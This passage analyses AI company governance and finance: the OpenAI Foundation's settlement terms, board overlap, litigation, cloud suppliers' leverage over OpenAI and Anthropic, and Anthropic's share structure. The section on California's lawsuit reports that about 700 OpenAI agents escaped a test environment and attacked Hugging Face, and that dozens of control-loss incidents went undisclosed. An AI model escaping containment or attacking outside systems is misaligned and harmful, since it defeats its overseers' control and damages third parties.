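The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the settlement. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps.

A simplified comparison shows when that was a good trade. Let C be the total that investors and staff could collect under their caps, and V the total the company eventually pays out. Under the old terms the charity receives V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the new terms it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

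V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

The old terms are better for the charity once the company pays out more than about 1.35 times the capped claims.

OpenAI has not published C. The January 2023 documents for Microsoft's investment imply that it is about $242 billion, with $92 billion for Microsoft and roughly $150 billion for other investors and employees. The last three values of V in the table match OpenAI's valuations at the settlement, in March 2026, and in its November 2026 fundraising. The last column gives the value of C at which the old and new terms would be equally good.

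| Total paid out (V) | Old terms, if C is $242 billion | New terms | C at which the terms are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion | $148 billion |
| $327 billion | $85 billion | $85 billion | $242 billion |
| $500 billion | $258 billion | $130 billion | $370 billion |
| $852 billion | $610 billion | $222 billion | $630 billion |
| $1,250 billion | $1,008 billion | $325 billion | $925 billion |

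Based on the 2023 figures, the charity gave up a lot of money, but any capped investment after January 2023 would have raised C. If new investors' returns had been capped at seven times their investment, about the same multiple as Microsoft's, another $18 billion of investment would have made the two sets of terms equal at a payout of $500 billion.

The example leaves out several things:

- The caps were reportedly due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that applied to everyone, $242 billion would become about $600 billion after five increases.
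- Under the old terms the charity came last and might have waited decades. It can sell shares much sooner.
- The old nonprofit received about 2% even before investors reached their caps.
- New share sales reduce the 26%, and the warrant could increase it.
- A valuation is what investors will pay today for future profits, so the eventual payout could be far higher or lower.
- The old nonprofit could also have refused to pay out any profit at all.

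Uncertainty about V makes the old terms more valuable than they look. Suppose C is $400 billion, and there is a 90% chance that the company pays out $300 billion and a 10% chance that it pays out $3 trillion. Under the old terms the charity would probably get nothing, but its average payment would be $260 billion. Under the new terms the average would be $148 billion. OpenAI created the cap for the unlikely outcome in which AGI makes it enormously rich. So the settlement probably left the charity better off if payouts are modest and worse off if they are extraordinary, unless the caps had already grown so much that the old claim was worth little.

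Defenders can point out that Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and that Bonta's consent depended on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. Moelis's advisers could examine terms that the critics have never seen. Not For Private Gain concluded that outsiders could not judge the price properly without details of the old profit caps and the warrant.

The Foundation's first tax return since the settlement gives some idea of the warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. If the equity was 26% of the company, the rights were worth about another 5%. This is a useful addition, but far too small to replace the old claim in the scenario where the company pays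 out $3 trillion.

The warrant may also weaken the Foundation's caution. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards speed, which could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. The tenfold rise it requires, from $500 billion, would make the company worth at least $5 trillion by 2040. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a similar interest in growth, but the warrant adds a deadline.

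### Dilution since the settlement

Each time OpenAI sells new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any own a smaller percentage of the company. This applies to the Foundation and to Microsoft, which held about 27% after the recapitalization. Press accounts in November 2026 still put the Foundation's stake at 26%, a figure from October 2025. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would be worth $222 billion. The Vox article values the Foundation at about $180 billion, which would be 21% of $852 billion, but this estimate may use an older valuation, so it is weak evidence of how far the stake has fallen.

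Selling new shares lowers the Foundation's percentage stake but not the value of that stake, as long as new investors pay a fair price. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion and sold $50 billion of new shares, a 26% stake would fall to 25% but would still be worth $325 billion. The Foundation loses more when the company gives shares to staff, because no cash comes in, though it may benefit from the work those shares pay for.

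### Nearly the same people on both boards

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked that the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 against the investors' wishes. But most of those directors soon left, and their successors approved the conversion.

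A year after the settlement, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition graded OpenAI in its *OpenAI Report Card*. By then the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Two bank executives who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, took seats on both boards. The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

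A majority of the Foundation's board is six directors, so the two who do not also serve the company need the votes of at least four who do to pass anything. Dismissing the company's board would require most of the directors to vote against themselves or their colleagues. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plan did, but that for directors with both roles, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

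The overlap between the two boards matters less for safety than for other decisions, at least legally. On safety issues, the company's directors must put the mission first, so people who sit on both boards have consistent duties. On a price rise or a supply contract, their duties may differ, because the Foundation's directors must further the mission while the company's may balance it against profit.

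OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The coalition suspected that the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was facing an outcry over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. But he has the expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that someone should give up a seat at the company. By adding a newcomer, OpenAI met the deadline without reducing the number of directors who sit on both boards.

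The coalition also objected to the directors' outside investments. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the settlement, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned Cerebras shares. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The memorandum relies on directors having no interests that could compromise their judgement, but it lets the company's board decide whether they have any. These ties do not show that OpenAI paid too much.

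Two of the coalition's complaints are weaker. The coalition writes that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the document has no such clause. The closest clause requires the company to supply resources that the Foundation reasonably requests. The coalition also complains that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement. The memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere doesn't by itself change the directors' legal duties.

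OpenAI replies that the arrangement makes profit serve the mission. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and argued that as the company succeeds, the Foundation has more to give away. This answers the complaint that the charity got too little, but not the complaint about conflicting duties. If the Foundation's grants depend on the share price, its directors have both a charitable and a commercial reason to avoid decisions that would lower it.

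### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in August 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

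On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

The parties disputed when the alleged breach took place. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his claim was timely only if the breach happened, or he learned of it, after August 2021. He dated it to Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the judge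 had twice refused to end the case on these grounds before the trial because the facts were in dispute.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict found that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit. That overstates the verdict, because the jurors answered only the first question on their form. Molo said after the verdict that he planned to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

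After the verdict, the attorneys general are the most likely to test the settlement in court. Bonta agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. He could therefore reopen the matter if he found OpenAI had misled him.

### $167 billion in assets and the grants so far

The Foundation's $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Nearly all of the new wealth consists of claims on a single private company, so the Foundation cannot spend it without selling shares or borrowing.

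| Period | Grants |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | About $7.6 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million, to more than 200 organisations |
| Eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion approved, of which hundreds of millions paid |

The 2025 grants came to about 0.02% of the Foundation's year-end assets. They included $40.5 million for local groups working on issues such as AI literacy and veterans' mental health, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). It had approved that much by December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), so it was ahead of schedule.

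One billion dollars is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. If the foundation were legally a private foundation, American law would generally require it to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion. But it would be unreasonable to expect a charity that had almost no staff in 2025 to spend that much well in 2026. The better test is how quickly it spends the $25 billion it has committed to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI gave no timetable for this in October 2025, and at $1 billion a year it would take until about 2050.

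Some of the Foundation's causes could also help the company. Not For Private Gain gives the example of training programmes for people whose jobs AI threatens. The Foundation might prefer to teach them to use ChatGPT, and might hesitate to fund research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's models.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and misled the public about them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27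 publicly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out. He told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases Bonta's two claims on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither law depends on OpenAI's being a charity, so Bonta could have sued an ordinary corporation over the same conduct. Florida, which had no part in the settlement, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for allegedly deceiving the public about ChatGPT's risks. California's lawsuit therefore shows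 that a state will take OpenAI to court, but it does little to test the powers that the attorneys general negotiated in 2025.

It does raise doubts about one of those powers. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet he needed a subpoena in September, and he complains that OpenAI answered with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes his account of its conduct, but if he is right, the meetings have not given him the information he needs to judge whether the Foundation is doing its job.

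The penalties could be trivial, depending on how a court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The sum would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer. Bonta also wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would affect what the company builds more than a fine would. The safety committee already has at least some power to require such changes, which raises the question of why it didn't prevent the attack. The memorandum clearly lets the committee halt a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and still being tested.

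### A charity takes a company public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to Inside Philanthropy, and has since postponed the listing until 2027. Bracy writes that the listing would be the first time a charity of this kind had taken a company it controls public. In July, EyesOnOpenAI asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had disclosed what its structure could cost investors.

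The coalition wants investors to know that the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. Investors who took this warning seriously would pay less for the shares, leaving the Foundation with less to give away. Those who paid full price anyway would be betting that the Foundation will seldom use its powers.

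## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as suppliers and investors

The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors, but it doesn't own the computers OpenAI depends on. Rikap argues that owning the computers gives a company control over the AI labs that depend on them. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a study for the British think tank Common Wealth, she calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" and argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most AI start-ups without having to buy them.

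### Control through the cloud

Rikap compares the arrangement to a hotel franchise. The company behind a hotel brand may own none of the buildings, but it dictates how the hotels operate and takes a share of their revenue. Cloud companies have similar power over start-ups, which can rarely afford their own data centres. A cloud company gives start-ups free credits that they can spend only on its cloud, and they then build their products to run there. Many start-ups also sell through the cloud company's marketplace. On Amazon's marketplace, sellers pay a fee on every sale. Amazon also limits yearly price increases and can take up to three months to approve a new price.

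The three companies also provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Rikap found that Google had backed 136 of the AI companies that received funding between ChatGPT's release and February 2024, more than any investor except the start-up programmes Techstars and Y Combinator. Microsoft had backed 50 and Amazon 39.

These figures are better evidence of reach than of control. Two-thirds of $27 billion is $18 billion, and more than half of that could be one deal, the $10 billion Microsoft committed to OpenAI in January 2023. Google could hold small stakes in 136 companies without directing any of them. Rikap's evidence about cloud dependence is stronger, but it mostly concerns small firms. She acknowledges that larger customers can spread their work over several clouds, which costs more but helps them bargain, and frontier labs are among the largest cloud customers.

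Rikap also writes that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and turn an existing one into ChatGPT. She cites no source for this, though former employees told Kahn something similar about Microsoft's first investment. Her franchise comparison is also imperfect, because a hotel chain owns the brand and methods its franchisees need, whereas OpenAI owned the models and Microsoft needed a licence to use them. The terms of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI are therefore a better test of who controlled whom.

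### The Microsoft contract, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI 2019) and its preferred partner for commercial products (Bass 2019). OpenAI could no longer move its work to another cloud, even one with cheaper or more plentiful chips. When Microsoft invested again in January 2023, OpenAI (2023) confirmed that the exclusivity covered research, products and the API through which other businesses build on its models.

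A company that kept its data on Amazon's cloud could therefore buy Claude there, but not OpenAI's models. Anthropic's sales give some idea of what this cost OpenAI. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI did have access to one of those marketplaces, Microsoft's.

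Microsoft relaxed its terms in January 2025. It kept only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft later announced two larger revisions (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | What it stopped OpenAI from doing | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Training or running models on another cloud without Microsoft's agreement | Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it | Microsoft remained the "primary cloud partner" |
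| Sales | Selling its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud | The API stayed exclusive to Microsoft, but OpenAI could offer other products anywhere | OpenAI could sell everything on any cloud, though normally on Microsoft's first |
| Licence | Keeping its models from Microsoft, or licensing them to Microsoft's competitors | Extended to 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Still runs to 2032, but no longer exclusive |
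| Revenue share | Keeping all the money from its sales | Due until experts confirmed AGI | Due until 2030 whatever the technology can do, up to a total cap |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a reposted news report. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on its cloud, The Decoder reported, but the April revision of their agreement ended those payments.

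The contract's AGI clause mainly restricted Microsoft. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, a decision that could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Under the October agreement, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration, and Microsoft's licence would continue afterwards. In April 2026 the companies also made the revenue share independent of technical progress, and Willison (2026) concluded that the clause no longer had any effect.

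OpenAI thus gained commercial freedom in the negotiations but lost its power to keep AGI from its largest investor. It may have considered this a good trade, since the clause granting that power was hard to apply and likely to lead to a lawsuit. But the clause was one of the few parts of the contract that favoured the charity's mission over sales.

Some terms affected what OpenAI could release. According to Microsoft, the October 2025 agreement newly allowed OpenAI to publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. The agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models intended only for internal use, until 2030 at the latest. Microsoft promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but did not specify in its announcement whether the Foundation's safety committee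 could stop it from using a model whose release the committee had halted.

### How much Microsoft needs OpenAI

Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and roughly as much as OpenAI took in from its own customers. If Microsoft's 20% share applied to all of OpenAI's sales, it would account for about $2 billion of the $10 billion, and most of the rest would be payment for computing.

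Microsoft would hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off. An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion for services it had already received (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

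OpenAI would still suffer more than Microsoft from a split. Its payments to Microsoft equaled nearly half of its adjusted costs for the quarter, though the two companies' accounts may not match exactly. Microsoft could lose 11% of its revenue and remain very profitable, but OpenAI could not quickly replace the computing Microsoft supplies.

But "satellite" is too strong a word for OpenAI in 2026. Before the April revision, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft complained but took no legal action. It then gave up its exclusive rights.

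### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google held 13.4%, excluding the extra shares the banks bought. Both hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote. Their contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but the caps do little to protect Anthropic because each company can waive its own, and Amazon already holds more than 12%.

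The supply contracts are much more demanding. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) adds up the minimum that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves their computers idle. The table combines these minimums with details from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), and includes SpaceX for comparison. The last column compares each contract's average yearly value with the supplier's total revenue.

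| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave | Share of supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | After a serious breach, or in part if Microsoft never delivers the capacity | 2.1% |
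| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | 63% |

Anthropic matters less to the three cloud companies' sales than OpenAI does to Microsoft's. Amazon, however, valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with it over the next decade. If Amazon used its contract to extract higher fees from Anthropic, it could lose more on its shares than it gained. Those shares also give Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's growth, whether or not anyone at Amazon asks Anthropic to release models faster.

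SpaceX has no comparable interest as a shareholder to restrain it, and it owns a competing lab, xAI. It can cancel on the same 90 days' notice. Anthropic expected to be spending about $3.1 billion a month with SpaceX by December 2026, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Replacing that much capacity in three months would be very hard. But cancelling would lose SpaceX a contract equal to 63% of its revenue, so Musk has more to gain from threatening to cancel than from doing it.

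Some suppliers attach conditions to their financing. Google can defer part of its financing if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on milestones for computing capacity. If holding back a model reduced Anthropic's sales, the company could therefore lose some financing just when it needed it.

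The November share sale made this problem less serious. The seven buyers in the $26 billion private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC, and all received Class N stock. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion purchase reduced its remaining conditional financing to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that at once. About $27.5 billion from Google, Amazon and AMD still depends on conditions, a modest sum compared with the $117 billion Anthropic raised.

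### Following a dollar around the circle

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends the dollar renting Amazon's computers, and those computers cost Amazon 60 cents to provide.

| Step | Change in Amazon's cash | Change in Anthropic's cash | What Amazon can report |
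| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon buys the shares | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | An investment of $1 |
| Anthropic rents the computers | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | Revenue of $1 |
| Amazon pays its running costs | −$0.60 | None | Profit of 40 cents |
| Total | −$0.60 | None | Shares worth $1 and a profit of 40 cents |

Amazon has in effect bought $1 of shares with computing that cost it 60 cents. Nobody has done anything improper, and Anthropic has received real computing services. But Amazon's revenue has risen by $1 without any outside customer paying, and an investor who saw only that figure might overestimate demand for AI.

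The danger of circular financing depends on whether Anthropic can earn enough from the computers to pay for them. In the third quarter its sales exceeded its compute costs, so revenue from customers could have covered the whole bill. In that case the arrangement resembles a car maker lending to a buyer with a good salary. If sales fall short, the lab can pay its bills only while investors keep supplying money. When they stop, the supplier loses a customer and the value of its shares in the lab at the same time, and may be left with empty data centres built for that customer.

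OpenAI is closer to this danger because its revenue covers only about half its costs. If Amazon makes the planned investment and OpenAI spends it on Trainium capacity, Amazon will finance purchases that OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is even more circular, because Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. Anthropic would owe about $1.56 for every $1 of rent it deferred for five years, or $1.90 at the 13% rate that applies to notes issued during a breach.

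According to Forkast, a separate financing vehicle borrows to buy Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and its lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating. Broadcom is Anthropic's lessor, potential lender and shareholder, and it also backs loans made by others. Its supply contract with Anthropic is worth about 39% of Broadcom's yearly revenue. A bad year for Anthropic would hurt Broadcom in several ways.

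The profits that suppliers report on their investments are also less certain than cash. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors points out that a lender and a borrower can have legitimate reasons to value a debt differently, but the $15.7 billion gap is nearly as large as Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

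### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It ordered the five companies to supply information in January 2024, and its staff published a report a year later. By then the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) quotes the staff's finding that the cloud companies had obtained "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees. Staff also found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have.

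That access matters because all three cloud companies develop their own AI models. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of inputs they need. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) lists computing resources and engineering talent among these inputs.

The FTC described possible harms but did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and two commissioners dissented in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) begins by stressing AI's promise for innovation and economic growth. Khan left office three days after the report came out. That August, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), still considered the report's significance uncertain.

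The UK's Competition and Markets Authority came closer to answering Rikap's question. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. The authority did not think Microsoft's later investments had given the company control over OpenAI's commercial policy, so it had no new merger to investigate. It had closed its inquiry into Google and Anthropic in November 2024 because it found no material influence. It had ended its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

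Rikap had predicted this kind of result. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Policy and Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that competition authorities concentrate on mergers between companies in the same market and so miss power that comes from cloud contracts and minority investments. She adds that a large company can avoid scrutiny by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. The British authority treated that hiring as a merger before approving it, so the rules are more flexible than she suggests. But they still apply mainly to a change of control at a particular moment, and a lab can become dependent on a supplier gradually through repeated orders.

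### Several suppliers and unused rights

The labs mainly defend themselves by arguing that they no longer depend on one company. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and presents this as a source of resilience. Rewriting software for three kinds of chip costs money, but it makes a lab less vulnerable to threats from any one supplier. OpenAI's renegotiation with Microsoft also shows that a lab with enough customers can win back rights it once sold.

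Using several suppliers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't reduce the total bill. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time. The agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal also committed OpenAI to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft. Both labs now have more choice about where to buy compute, but these commitments make it harder for them to buy less.

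Zinner also points out, in the labs' favour, that a supplier may hold rights without ever having used them to pressure Anthropic. The published contracts contain no example of Amazon or Google changing a decision about Claude. There is some evidence of influence over OpenAI in the former employees' accounts of the push towards products and in Nadella's advice on new directors in November 2023.

An unused right can still have an effect, because managers may avoid a decision that would trigger it. Anthropic, for example, can take into account that Google's financing depends on revenue without Google having to mention it. Such influence is difficult to prove, since a lab that wants to grow anyway would behave the same way. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Rikap's: suppliers can make some choices expensive, and a supplier with exclusive rights can forbid a few, but none of the three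 clouds seems able to run a frontier lab through its contracts alone.

### Proposals to separate clouds from labs

The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed regulating AI with the kind of rules that governed railways and utilities. One of these is structural separation, which would bar a company that runs a cloud from also competing in the market for AI models. The US Congress imposed a similar rule in 1906, when it prohibited railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because they could favour their own freight over a competitor's. Separation would remove Google's conflict of interest as Anthropic's supplier and competitor, but it would require Google to give up either its cloud or Google DeepMind.

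A ban on owning shares in labs would be simpler and would do less. It would stop suppliers from financing their customers through equity, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic already carry no general vote. Under Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A forced sale would therefore give votes to the new owners of about 28% of the company, and Anthropic would still owe the three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion.

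Rules about contracts would more directly address the source of the suppliers' power. Regulators could ban exclusive deals, require cloud companies to offer competing labs equal terms, or forbid investments that depend on how much computing a lab buys. The labs would then need to raise money elsewhere. Anthropic's listing suggests they could do so while investors are enthusiastic, since buyers in the public offering paid more than three times as much as the seven suppliers. OpenAI might find it harder because its losses are much larger.

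Rikap doubts that regulation is enough, because a lab that must earn a profit will still build what makes money. She wants an international public institution with its own computers, access to public data and salaries that could attract researchers back from technology companies. This would break the dependence most completely, but it would need far more money than governments have usually offered. When Rikap wrote, the British government had committed £300 million to its shared computing facility for AI research, about half of what Google had been spending on each data centre.

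## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Anthropic rents computers from companies that also finance it, so no legal structure could make it fully independent. Its founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, aimed more narrowly to stop investors from choosing who runs the company. They registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Willison (2026) quotes its first charter, in which the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

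Stockholders usually elect a company's directors, whatever its stated purpose, and might vote out those who gave up a year's sales for safety. Anthropic wanted directors with the accountability and incentives to balance profit against public benefit at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would affect many people outside it. It therefore gave trustees who own no Anthropic shares the power to choose some of the directors, and eventually most of them.

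### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic created Class T, the trust's special share class, when it closed a funding round in May 2023. Morley and colleagues described a plan in which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Linking the trust's power to fundraising made sense because investors with more money in the company have more reason to press for a return.

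Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than a year before directors appointed by its trust became a majority of the board. They gained that majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. In Anthropic's announcement, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience bringing new medicines to patients safely in a heavily regulated industry.

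The trust's majority didn't last long in practice. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. Its three directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three were Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, who is the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so while the seat was empty, the Amodeis and Razavi could win any vote against the trust's three directors.

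The listing also ended the investors' right to their own board seat. All three seats outside the trust's control are now filled by the general stockholder vote, in which the founders have a majority, so the listing increased the founders' control over the board.

### Five classes of shares

The cover of the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 17 November describes the structure as "novel". There are five classes of common stock:

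| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
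| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Full |

Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the founders' 50.1%. A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes. If they cannot reach a majority, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If the majority rule counts only those who remain, two of the last three founders, possibly a brother and sister, could control the general vote.

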